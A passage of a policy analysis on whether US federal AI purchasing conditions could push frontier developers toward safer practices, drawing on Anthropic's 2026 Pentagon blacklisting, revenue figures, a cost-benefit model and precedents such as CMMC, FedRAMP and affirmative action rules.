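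OpenAI's agreement for classified work raises a similar problem, because OpenAI reports keeping limits on the same two uses and running its own filters. Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security users. It could not see the results of the monitoring, which could not block requests. The department could reply that OpenAI's limits mostly follow existing law and policy, so officials still make the final decision. That changes who has authority, but it does not make Anthropic more likely to sabotage its software.

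The department had a good reason to stop buying Claude once Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, but its reasons for blacklisting the company were much weaker.

### Who decides what counts as safe?

Excluding Anthropic worked as a selective incentive, but the standard companies had to meet was accepting every lawful use. Companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms got access to its classified networks, and Anthropic did not. A future administration could use the same power to reward careful development, but only if it wanted to and defined safety that way.

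A purchasing rule that required only "safe and reliable AI" could support two different meanings of "safe." An official could reasonably call a military model safe if it always follows lawful orders. Anthropic would say a model is safe if its customers don't use it for tasks it performs unreliably. A developer would have to guess which meaning the current officials held.

The dispute could also make developers less open about their models' weaknesses. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to voice its doubts publicly, or to raise them only in private negotiations.

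However, Anthropic's two limits, like OpenAI's, restricted the customer, whereas a frontier safety condition would mainly restrict the developer.

| Measure | Example | Whom it restricts | Its part in the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limit | No use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare | The customer | Anthropic refused to give it up |
| Built-in refusal | Claude refuses to help make biological weapons | Anyone using that version of the model | The D.C. Circuit treated built-in restrictions as part of the risk |
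| Development practice | Testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights | The developer | It was not what the two sides were negotiating about |

Anthropic's exclusion is poor evidence that the government punishes companies for careful development. A developer can accept "any lawful use" and still be careful, and Anthropic could have kept both limits while neglecting testing and security.

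Built-in refusals are harder to separate from the dispute. The D.C. Circuit mentioned Claude's refusal to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons as an example of the restrictions Anthropic builds in. The court did not say that this refusal made Claude a security risk. But officials could use its reasoning to argue against any safeguard that sometimes blocks a government user, and filters strict enough to stop people from making poisons will occasionally block government scientists too.

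A well-written safety condition could reduce this problem. The government could require models to refuse help with pathogens and specify how authorised laboratories could get an exception. The department would then find it hard to call that refusal a supply chain risk, because the developer would be following its customer's instructions.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could even help a government enforce such a condition. Because the court distinguished refusing a contract term from expressing an opinion, a developer excluded for refusing a testing requirement would find it harder to claim retaliation for speech. Section 4713 also fits some poor development practices better than it fits Anthropic's limits. If a developer protected its weights so badly that a foreign intelligence service could alter a model before delivery, the department would face the kind of sabotage Congress had in mind.

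## Is federal business worth enough to change a frontier developer's conduct?

The direct federal contracts on public record are worth well under 1% of OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue. Those contracts can pay for extra tests and record-keeping, but not for the cost of delaying an important model by a month. Exclusion from federal business is a bigger threat than losing a contract because it can also scare off private customers. Even so, Anthropic's sales grew almost sixfold between February 2026, when the government blacklisted it, and the end of October.

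### When does compliance pay?

A developer that cared only about profit would accept a federal safety condition if:

p × V + S > C

- V is the yearly profit it could make from federal business.
- p is how much compliance raises its chance of winning that business.
- S is the extra yearly profit from other customers who follow the government's lead, such as a state that copies the condition.
- C is the yearly cost of complying, including sales lost to delay.

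p is easy to overestimate because it is the amount by which complying raises a developer's chance of keeping its federal business, which can be much smaller than the chance itself. Suppose a developer would have a 90% chance of keeping that business if it complied and a 60% chance if it refused, because agencies often grant waivers. Then p is only 0.3. If agencies never granted waivers, a developer that refused would have no chance, and p would be 0.9. Agencies could therefore triple the reward for complying without spending more.

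### How much do agencies pay?

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements had a ceiling of $200 million each over two years, or at most $100 million a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so $100 million would be 0.2% of it. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), so its share would be 0.12%.

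The Pentagon has legally committed far less than the ceiling. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists only $2.0 million in obligations under OpenAI's agreement, in a record last updated in March 2026. The initial awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI were about the same size. OpenAI's training deal with US Cyber Command is larger, at $3.5 million according to HigherGov. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the four agreements would total $800 million only if the department used all its options.

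Public databases of federal contracts generally leave out classified ones, and they list a sale through a reseller under the reseller's name. If an agency buys ChatGPT from Carahsoft along with other software, an outsider may not be able to tell how much of the money reaches OpenAI.

In court filings in March 2026, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, put the recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts at more than $150 million a year. Ramasamy expected more than $500 million from the public sector as a whole, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

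Even the whole federal AI market is small compared with these companies. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) analysed 1,743 contracts dating from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under them, or about $2.8 billion a year. The analysis covers contracts whose descriptions mention AI, so it probably misses some chatbots that agencies bought as ordinary software. It also includes a lot of work unrelated to frontier models.

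| Measure of federal business | Amount per year | Share of OpenAI's revenue | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded obligations under one Pentagon agreement | About $1 million | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| Full ceiling of one Pentagon agreement | $100 million | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Pentagon revenue Anthropic expected before the ban | $150 million | 0.3% | 0.19% |
| Public-sector revenue Anthropic expected before the ban | $500 million | 1% | 0.6% |
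| All the AI contracts Denford and colleagues counted | $2.8 billion | 5.6% | 3.5% |

The incentive has also weakened as private sales have grown. In February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at roughly $14 billion a year, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. The $500 million it expected from the public sector was 3.6% of that, but would have been 0.6% of its annual revenue rate eight months later.

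Other companies have more at stake. Palantir earned $2.4 billion from government contracts in 2025, about 54% of its revenue, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, so it could hardly ignore a condition on federal sales. Palantir's platform runs other companies' models, so it could also pass the condition on to those developers and would have a strong reason to enforce it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sells the government rocket launches as well as Grok, but an agency would have trouble justifying refusing to buy a launch over how xAI tests its chatbot.

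### A worked example

The following example is invented, but its $50 billion figure is close to OpenAI's revenue, and its $100 million figure is close to the yearly ceiling of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement.

A developer earns $50 billion a year and is about to release a model that will bring in 5% of that, or $2.5 billion a year. To meet a federal safety condition, it must test the model for two more weeks before release. Two weeks of the model's sales are worth about $96 million, which is C.

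Suppose the developer could receive $100 million a year from federal business and, generously, that all of it is profit. If compliance raises its chance of winning the business by 0.5, the reward is worth $50 million. Other customers would have to provide more than $46 million for compliance to pay. The table shows how that gap changes with the length of the delay and with p.

| Delay | Cost of delay | S needed if p = 0.1 | S needed if p = 0.5 | S needed if p = 1 |
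|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $48 million | $38 million | None | None |
| 2 weeks | $96 million | $86 million | $46 million | None |
| 4 weeks | $192 million | $182 million | $142 million | $92 million |
| 8 weeks | $385 million | $375 million | $335 million | $285 million |

At p = 0.5, federal business pays for a delay of about a week. If V were only the $1 million a year that the Pentagon has obligated, federal business would pay for a delay of less than two hours.

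A delay may cost less than this, because some customers will keep paying for the old model while they wait and the developer saves the cost of running the new one. But if a rival releases a better model during those two weeks, customers may switch and stay away for a year. Delays also add up. A developer that delayed four such models a year by two weeks each would lose the amount in the table's eight-week row.

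The result is very different for precautions that don't delay a release. Suppose an outside audit and an incident-reporting system cost the developer $10 million a year. With V still at $100 million, compliance pays when p exceeds 0.1, even if no other customer cares. So federal business is probably large enough to reward audits, reports and tests that can run alongside other launch preparations.

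C is higher for a developer that wasn't already going to run the tests, because it also has to hire people who know how.

### Will other customers follow?

In the two-week example, whether compliance pays depends on S, the profit from other customers. State and local governments are the most likely to follow a federal standard, because they can now buy on some of the same terms. In September 2026 GSA arranged a 50% discount on ChatGPT usage for federal, state, local and tribal governments. Anthropic offers the same governments a 40% discount until January 2029, according to GSA.

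OpenAI estimates that its agreement extends eligibility to a public workforce of about 23 million people, most of whom work outside the federal government. To earn the missing $46 million, a developer would need an extra $2 a year in profit per worker. That does not seem far-fetched, but state and local governments would have to prefer developers that met the condition, and at present they get the discount whether or not a developer meets it.

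The new deals charge by use, so V can grow. The earlier $1 offers were probably meant to lead to that growth. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* describes the first year as a chance to become established before charging full prices, and compares this to Palantir's start with small pilot projects. GAO found that agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. Before the ban, Anthropic expected its public-sector business to grow to billions of dollars within five years.

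A developer might therefore accept a loss now to protect much larger sales later. If it expected $2 billion a year in federal profit by 2031, a p of 0.5 would make compliance worth $1 billion a year by then. But it would have to expect the safety condition to last much longer than OMB's red-teaming requirement did.

The contracts that Denford and colleagues examined could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, and the Department of Defense accounts for 98.9% of that. A safety condition that covered every civilian agency but not the Pentagon would therefore apply to only about 1% of the potential spending. The Pentagon also doesn't include safety in its primary purchasing criteria.

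Access to classified work may be worth more to a developer than the contract price. Engineers learn how their models perform on problems they could not otherwise see, and a bank may reason that a model good enough for the Pentagon is good enough for its own records. OpenAI and xAI launched government business units when they won their 2025 awards. Nobody has published an estimate of the value of a reputation gained through federal work, but Anthropic has estimated how much losing it could cost.

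### What did exclusion cost Anthropic?

Anthropic's executives estimated the potential losses in March 2026, when they asked a court to block the blacklisting. Chief financial officer Krishna Rao said that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue was at risk from Defense Department work alone. Rao also expected the company to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other firms that depend on the department. Losses across the whole business could reach multiple billions of dollars, depending on how many customers interpreted the ban in the broadest way.

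The dispute had already disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions, according to chief commercial officer Paul Smith. One customer had paused a $15 million contract. A financial technology company had cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, citing the "situation" with the Pentagon. Another partner had replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost more than $100 million in expected sales.

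Even if "multiple billions" means only $2 billion, the loss from exclusion would be 20 times the yearly ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement. In the two-week example, a developer that saw a 5% chance of that loss would have an expected loss of $100 million, enough to justify the $96 million delay without any award.

But most of the $2 billion would come from Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic, which had no legal basis. If a lawful exclusion would cost a developer $300 million, the chance of exclusion would have to be about one in three to justify the same delay.

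The broadest version of the ban would also have threatened Anthropic's ability to run Claude at all. The company gets computing power from Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military. If they had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the military, Anthropic could have lost its suppliers along with its customers. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) said the contract dispute also put investors' money in danger.

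The outcome was far better than the worst case. Anthropic's yearly revenue rate rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by about June and $81 billion in October. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and nearly $17 billion in the third quarter, 12 times as much as a year earlier (Kitson 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*).

Investors also kept backing Anthropic. A $65 billion funding round valued the company at about $965 billion while the Pentagon still officially considered it a security risk. By October it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of that, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On November 2 it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), a further step towards selling shares to the public.

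This does not prove that exclusion is harmless. Judge Lin blocked most of the ban 27 days after Trump announced it, so customers did not face the full ban for long. Anthropic might also have grown faster without the dispute.

Anthropic's rapid growth also gave it unusual protection. Demand for Claude was straining the supply of computing power, so Anthropic could sell any capacity freed by a lost customer to someone else. A developer with weaker demand could not replace lost sales so easily. OpenAI's revenue rate did not grow in October or November, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was still far from profitable. Exclusion from federal business might hurt OpenAI more than it hurt Anthropic, but delaying a release might also hurt OpenAI more.

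Anthropic also did not base its decision on money. It refused the Pentagon's terms despite the threat of exclusion, and told the federal court for the Northern District of California that giving up its two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A developer with such convictions may take safety precautions even at a loss, so it needs a reward least. A purchasing condition has to change the conduct of companies that would otherwise decide based on cost.

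How the government punishes a company also affects what other companies learn from the punishment. In June 2026, during a later standoff between Anthropic and the administration, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear of losing billions to a similar order. That fear could make a developer test more carefully. But if the developer can't predict what will trigger an order, good relations with officials may protect it more than better tests would.

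### Can agencies refuse a leading model?

An agency can withhold its business only if it can manage without the product. According to Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), Claude was reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model, and the only one on its classified systems, when the department banned it. By May the department had agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks.

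So the government can refuse a leading supplier, at least when it cares enough about the disputed term. But the Pentagon had other suppliers to turn to, because Anthropic's rivals had accepted "any lawful use". If every leading developer rejected a safety condition, the department would have to give up either the condition or the best models. Officials would be in a much stronger position if they got one or two leading developers to agree before announcing the requirement to the rest.

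It is harder for the government to refuse to buy a model that can do something its rivals cannot. In April, while the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was still in force, OMB was preparing procedures for agencies to use the company's new Mythos model, and NASA had begun deploying it, according to news reports cited by the federal court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic was offering Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work, and agencies evidently wanted it despite the dispute.

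A developer with a model like that can expect a waiver. Suppose it has a 95% chance of keeping its federal business if it meets a safety condition and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Then p is 0.15, and with $100 million of federal profit at stake, the reward for meeting the condition is $15 million, enough to pay for about two days' delay in the earlier example. So the incentive is weakest for the developer with the most capable model, which may well be the model that most needs careful testing.

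Agencies also become dependent on products they already use. Staff get used to one chatbot, and programmers connect it to the department's records. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," Tillipman wrote in a paper quoted by FedScoop. Tillipman argues that vendors' steep discounts have already reduced the government's bargaining power, and notes that federal purchasing rules warn against prices set below cost to win a first contract.

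GSA's newer deal with OpenAI helps a little because it has no minimum order or spending commitment, so an agency can move its work to another developer without paying for a subscription it no longer uses. It would still have to retrain staff and rebuild connections to its own systems, which could easily cost more than the chatbot. Keeping a second developer's model connected and tested would add to an agency's costs every year, but without that backup, a threat to stop buying isn't very convincing.

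## Have purchasing conditions changed suppliers' conduct in other fields?

Purchasing conditions have sometimes changed how suppliers behave. Affirmative action requirements changed whom federal contractors hired, and the change continued after companies stopped contracting with the government. Cybersecurity rules for defense contractors have worked less well. For years, contractors mostly assessed their own compliance, and auditors repeatedly found companies that lacked basic protections.

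### Defense cybersecurity on the honour system

Since 2016, federal contractors that hold non-public information about a contract have had to meet 15 security requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Defense contractors must meet 110 if they hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical data about a weapon. The rules exempt contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, a category that may include some AI software.

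Bidders only had to attest that they complied or would comply. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), requested by the defense secretary, examined whether they did. It started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth $1 million or more. Seventeen dropped out of the sample, mostly because their contracts had expired or did not involve the protected information. The auditors found deficiencies at all nine that remained, including weak passwords and known vulnerabilities that nobody had fixed.

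The auditors examined nine companies that were not chosen at random, so their findings cannot show how common these failures were. But they also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved protected information. A contractor that had spent nothing on security could give the same assurance as one that had spent heavily, and could probably charge less.

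The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) reviewed five audits covering 29 contractors. In four of the five, auditors still found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Of the 116 recommendations in those audits, 24 were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

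### The move to outside checks, and its suspension

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Congress told it to build on this programme when protecting AI models. CMMC mostly added checks to existing requirements. Companies with the least sensitive information would still assess themselves. Those with defense-related controlled information would need to be assessed by an accredited private firm every three years, and government assessors would inspect those with the most sensitive information.

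Suppliers objected to the cost. Schoemaker reports that the department cut the number of suppliers needing an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085, and estimated the yearly cost at about $14,300 for a self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside assessment and certification. Neither figure includes the cost of the security measures themselves. About three-quarters of defense companies are small businesses, for which $37,000 could wipe out the profit on a modest contract.

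There were also too few assessors. By December 2025 the programme had 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors, according to GAO. To assess 78,085 companies every three years, each firm would have to complete about 280 assessments a year. Officials told GAO that they could deal with shortages by granting waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

The first phase of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which relied mainly on self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025. The second phase, with widespread outside assessments, was due to start a year later, but the War Department suspended it on July 13, 2026. Lopez (2026), in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, reports that officials blamed a shortage of assessors and costs that were driving small companies away from defense work. SC Media's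 *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts the cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion.

In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also questioned the method, arguing that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment describes a company on one day while attackers keep changing their methods. CMMC also ignored the machinery on suppliers' production lines. More than half of the about 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the pause.

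These are reasonable criticisms of a three-yearly inspection, but they apply at least as strongly to self-assessment. The Department of War now relies on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", according to its *About CMMC* page. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms and so has a stake in their work, agreed that the programme could cut unnecessary cost and duplicate paperwork, but defended the use of private assessors. In late October the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

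CMMC may already have had some effect. A survey for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, found that contractors gave themselves record scores in 2026. But only 65% were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 94% in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Perhaps the prospect of an outside assessment made companies examine their own claims more carefully. In a 2026 survey reported by MeriTalk, 63% of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. Almost all of them had paid for help to prepare, so the assessors evidently found problems that the companies and their advisers had missed.

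Neither survey has a comparison group. They cannot show how secure these contractors would have been without CMMC, or whether the companies with higher scores suffered fewer break-ins.

### When contractors lied about their scores

False Claims Act cases gave defense contractors another reason to be honest about their cybersecurity. In October 2021, the Justice Department began a campaign against contractors that misrepresented it. In 2022, the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle a case that its former head of cybersecurity, Brian Markus, had brought as a whistleblower.

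A later case shows how much a precise standard helps. The defense contractor MORSE Corp reported a security score of 104 out of a maximum of 110. Its true score was minus 142, according to DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026), and the company paid $4.6 million to settle. The scoring system deducts points for each missing requirement, so investigators could compare the company's claim with its actual safeguards.

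Investigators could not have scored a vaguer promise, such as OpenAI's commitment to see risks "sufficiently minimized", in the same way.

These cases probably deter companies whose employees know the truth and are willing to report it, but they are much too rare to replace routine checks. By October 2023 the inspector general had helped with five investigations under the campaign, while the Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies.

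### An entry gate for cloud services

FedRAMP, the cloud security programme that GSA applies to chatbots, has required outside checks since OMB created it in 2011. For a service of moderate sensitivity, a provider must meet more than 300 security controls and pay an accredited assessor to test them. Traditionally, the provider also needed an agency to sponsor it. Once the service is authorised, other agencies can rely on the same evidence, and the provider must keep scanning for vulnerabilities and repeat the assessment every year.

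Agencies have not always enforced the FedRAMP requirement. GAO found in a 2019 review that 15 of 24 major agencies had used cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, and one agency was using 90 of them. But the number of authorisations, counting each agency's approval separately, rose from 390 to 926 in the two years to July 2019, so many providers did think federal business was worth an outside inspection.

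A first FedRAMP authorisation could take more than a year and cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. If it costs $1 million, a start-up with $5 million in sales must risk a fifth of its revenue before it has a federal customer, while the same expense would be negligible for Microsoft. The sponsorship rule made this worse, because an agency had little reason to sponsor a product it could not yet use. FedRAMP therefore very likely favoured large vendors, whether or not it improved security.

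In 2025 GSA began replacing much of the paperwork with automated checks under a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which does not require a sponsor. By July GSA had issued 114 authorisations that fiscal year, more than twice the previous year's total, and said the part of the wait it was responsible for had fallen from over a year to about five weeks. It planned to open the new route to more services in 2026. It also gave AI chatbots priority, so frontier developers benefited from the reform.

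It is harder to say whether FedRAMP made cloud services more secure. Providers with good security may have been more likely to apply, so comparing authorised and unauthorised services could give the programme too much credit. Authorisation also did not prevent a prominent breach in 2023, when Chinese hackers read State and Commerce Department emails stored in a FedRAMP-authorised Microsoft service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and needed to overhaul its security culture.

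The hackers had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created for consumer accounts, and a flaw in Microsoft's software let them use it to reach government mail. A buyer could therefore inspect the service it used and still be harmed by a weakness elsewhere in the company. A developer's original model weights could be a similar weakness.

### Software attestation ends before anyone measures it

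The federal rule that most resembled a frontier developer's promise to follow its own safety framework covered how companies write software. In 2020, hackers breached several agencies by hiding malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. President Biden's Executive Order 14028, issued in May 2021, told agencies to demand better development practices from their suppliers.

OMB turned the order into a purchasing condition in September 2022 and approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. A company had to attest that it followed certain practices, such as keeping the systems it used to build software separate and secure. The condition therefore covered the supplier's conduct as well as its product. Normally, nobody outside the company had to check the attestation.

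OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called it "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks. Agencies may still use the form and may require vendors to list a product's software components on request.

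"Unproven" is fair, since nobody had shown that the attestations prevented attacks, but the form had been in use for less than two years. Vought's memorandum gives no figures for the form's costs or results. The evidence on the burden is mixed. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, a software-security industry group, did not find the requirement especially burdensome and was more concerned that it covered only some of the recommended practices. Any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirement.

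That suggests careful companies had to do little for the attestation and gained little advantage from it, because a careless rival could sign the same form. It might still have led some executives to ask their engineers, before signing, whether the company did what the form said.

Before the withdrawal, the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the FAR, and many companies took this as a sign that it disliked the requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). A company that then put off improving its development practices because it expected the requirement to be withdrawn would have been right about the withdrawal.

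### Hiring rules whose effects outlasted the contracts

The best evidence that a purchasing condition can change a company's conduct comes from the affirmative action rules that President Trump repealed in 2025. Under Executive Order 11246, a contractor with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write a plan to recruit minorities and women, with numerical goals where they were underrepresented. The Labor Department reviewed some contractors' records and could bar those that refused to comply from federal contracts. The rules normally covered a contractor's whole workforce, including people who did no federal work.

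Researchers could measure the results because large employers had to report the race and sex of their workers every year. The economist Jonathan Leonard's *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment* (1984) compared changes at more than 68,000 contractor and non-contractor workplaces from 1974 to 1980. Contractors increased their employment of Black workers faster, and government compliance reviews had an additional effect. But contractors may have differed from other employers in ways Leonard could not observe.

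Conrad Miller dealt with much of this problem in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) by using reports from 1978 to 2004 to compare workplaces that became federal contractors at different times. If one factory won its first contract in 1985 and a similar factory won its first in 1992, the second factory gives some idea, until 1992, of what would have happened at the first without the duties. If contracts had gone to companies that were already diversifying, the Black share of their workers should have been rising unusually fast before the first contract. Miller found little sign of this.

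Five years after a workplace came under the rules, the Black share of its employees was on average 0.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, or eight more Black employees in a workforce of 1,000. The share kept rising at a similar pace after a workplace stopped being a contractor and no longer had to comply.

Miller argues that this happened partly because the rules led employers to screen applicants better. An employer that has paid for a better way to judge candidates has no reason to stop using it when a contract ends.

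Some AI safety practices could also outlast the federal contracts that required them. If a developer built a secure system for its model weights or an automated set of biology tests to meet a federal condition, it would probably keep them after losing the contract, because it would already have paid most of the cost. It would have much less reason to keep delaying each new model for a month, since every delay would cost more money.

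### Green buildings and the spread to private buyers

A purchasing rule can also influence companies that never sell to the government. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied California cities that required their own new public buildings to meet LEED, an environmental standard. A building earns LEED points for measures such as saving water and energy, and an outside body certifies the total. The city rules did not apply to private developers.

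Residents of cities that pass such rules probably care more about the environment, so private developers there might have built greener offices anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared these cities with others that were similar in characteristics such as size, income and support for environmental measures. Private developers adopted LEED more often in the cities with rules, and there was evidence of the same effect in neighbouring cities that had no such rule.

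The likely explanation is that city projects gave local architects and builders a reason to learn the standard. More of them obtained LEED credentials in those places. Once a city had several architects who knew the standard, a private developer could hire one without paying for the training.

This matters for AI because federal contracts bring in so little of a leading developer's revenue. If agencies required outside safety audits, the main effect might come from auditing firms that learned to examine frontier models for the government and could then sell the same service to a bank or a state. But architects could build on skills they already had, whereas few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. CMMC had only 633 certified assessors about five years after the Pentagon created it, and they were checking fairly ordinary computer security.

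### How much carries over to frontier AI?

The two conditions with measured effects relied on results that outsiders could count, and someone other than the supplier checked them. The hiring rules also lasted for decades and covered a large part of the economy.

| Condition | Measure of compliance | Who checked | How long it lasted | Evidence of changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense cybersecurity | 110 requirements | Mainly the contractor | Since 2016, with wider outside checks suspended | Rising self-reported scores, but repeated failures in audits |
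| FedRAMP | More than 300 controls for a moderate-level service | An accredited assessor and the government | Since 2011 | Many providers accepted inspection, with no good measure of security gained |
| Software attestation | A list of development practices | The vendor | Form in use for under two years | None published |
| Affirmative action | Share of workers from each group | The employer, with government reviews of some | Almost 60 years | More Black employees, even after the contracts ended |
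| City green-building rules | LEED points | An outside certifier | Varied by city | More private buildings using the standard |

Frontier AI safety has some of the features that made these conditions work. An outsider can check whether a developer ran a named test and who can access its model weights. Independent evaluators exist, though there are few. But the federal government is a small customer, and its AI purchasing rules have changed with each administration.

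The lack of a settled test of safety is a bigger obstacle. A building inspector can measure how much water a building uses, and everyone agrees that using less is better. A developer's biology test might show that a model gives almost no dangerous answers, but a determined user might get around its safeguards the next week. Counting tests would have a worse version of the weakness Davies saw in CMMC, because security experts know much more about protecting a computer network than anyone knows about proving a model safe.

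AI also changes much faster than the standards in these cases. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a new version of the 110 defense requirements in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the 2020 version. The bodies that train CMMC assessors told GAO that updating courses and exams could take up to a year after the rules change. Frontier developers release several models in a year, so a purchasing rule that listed particular AI tests could be out of date before any assessors were trained to apply it.

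Checking frontier AI developers is much easier because there are so few of them. A few well-trained teams could visit every one each year, avoiding the shortage of assessors that helped to stop CMMC. The cost would also matter less, because a $100,000 assessment that could ruin a small parts maker is trivial for OpenAI. But the Pentagon would find it harder to replace one of a handful of leading AI companies than one of thousands of parts makers.

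It would also be hard to tell whether the condition had worked. Miller could compare thousands of workplaces that came under the hiring rules in different years. A safety condition would apply to perhaps half a dozen frontier developers at once, while they also faced pressure from new state laws, lawsuits and customers. If they all tested more carefully afterwards, researchers would have no similar developers without federal contracts to compare them with.

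## How could a frontier safety condition be written and checked?

The federal government already tests some frontier models before release, and California makes large developers publish safety frameworks, but neither affects who wins a federal contract. A purchasing condition could change that by having agencies buy a frontier model only if its developer has given the government its safety framework, test results and security evidence, and keeps reporting serious incidents. Drafting this condition is manageable, but deciding which test results are good enough is much harder because experts haven't agreed on how to measure several of the dangers.

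### Voluntary tests before release

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs national security officials to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which could include companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, but Trump put off signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

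Trump's order does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for releasing a model, and it does not make volunteering a condition of federal contracts. A purchasing condition would be compatible with the order, since a developer that failed the condition could still sell its model to everyone else. But officials would need another source of authority to impose it.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 they presented it to those companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House was still keeping the text private on October 13, when *The Many Open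 Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the scheme a "de facto" licensing system.

Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models. During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model and log who uses it.

This could be expensive. In the earlier example, a four-week delay cost a developer $192 million, almost twice its yearly profit from federal business. A developer can avoid some of that cost by preparing for launch while the government tests. But officials have asked for models as close to release as possible, which makes the tests more realistic and leaves the developer less launch work to do during them.

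The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also tests models. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. It also warns that a voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

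### The accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House accord on "super intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and have a separate internal team check those controls. They should also hire an independent outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

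The accord is a better starting point for a purchasing standard than the executive order, which covers only hacking. Its signatories would find it awkward to call an outside audit unreasonable. But Trump described the accord as morally binding, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

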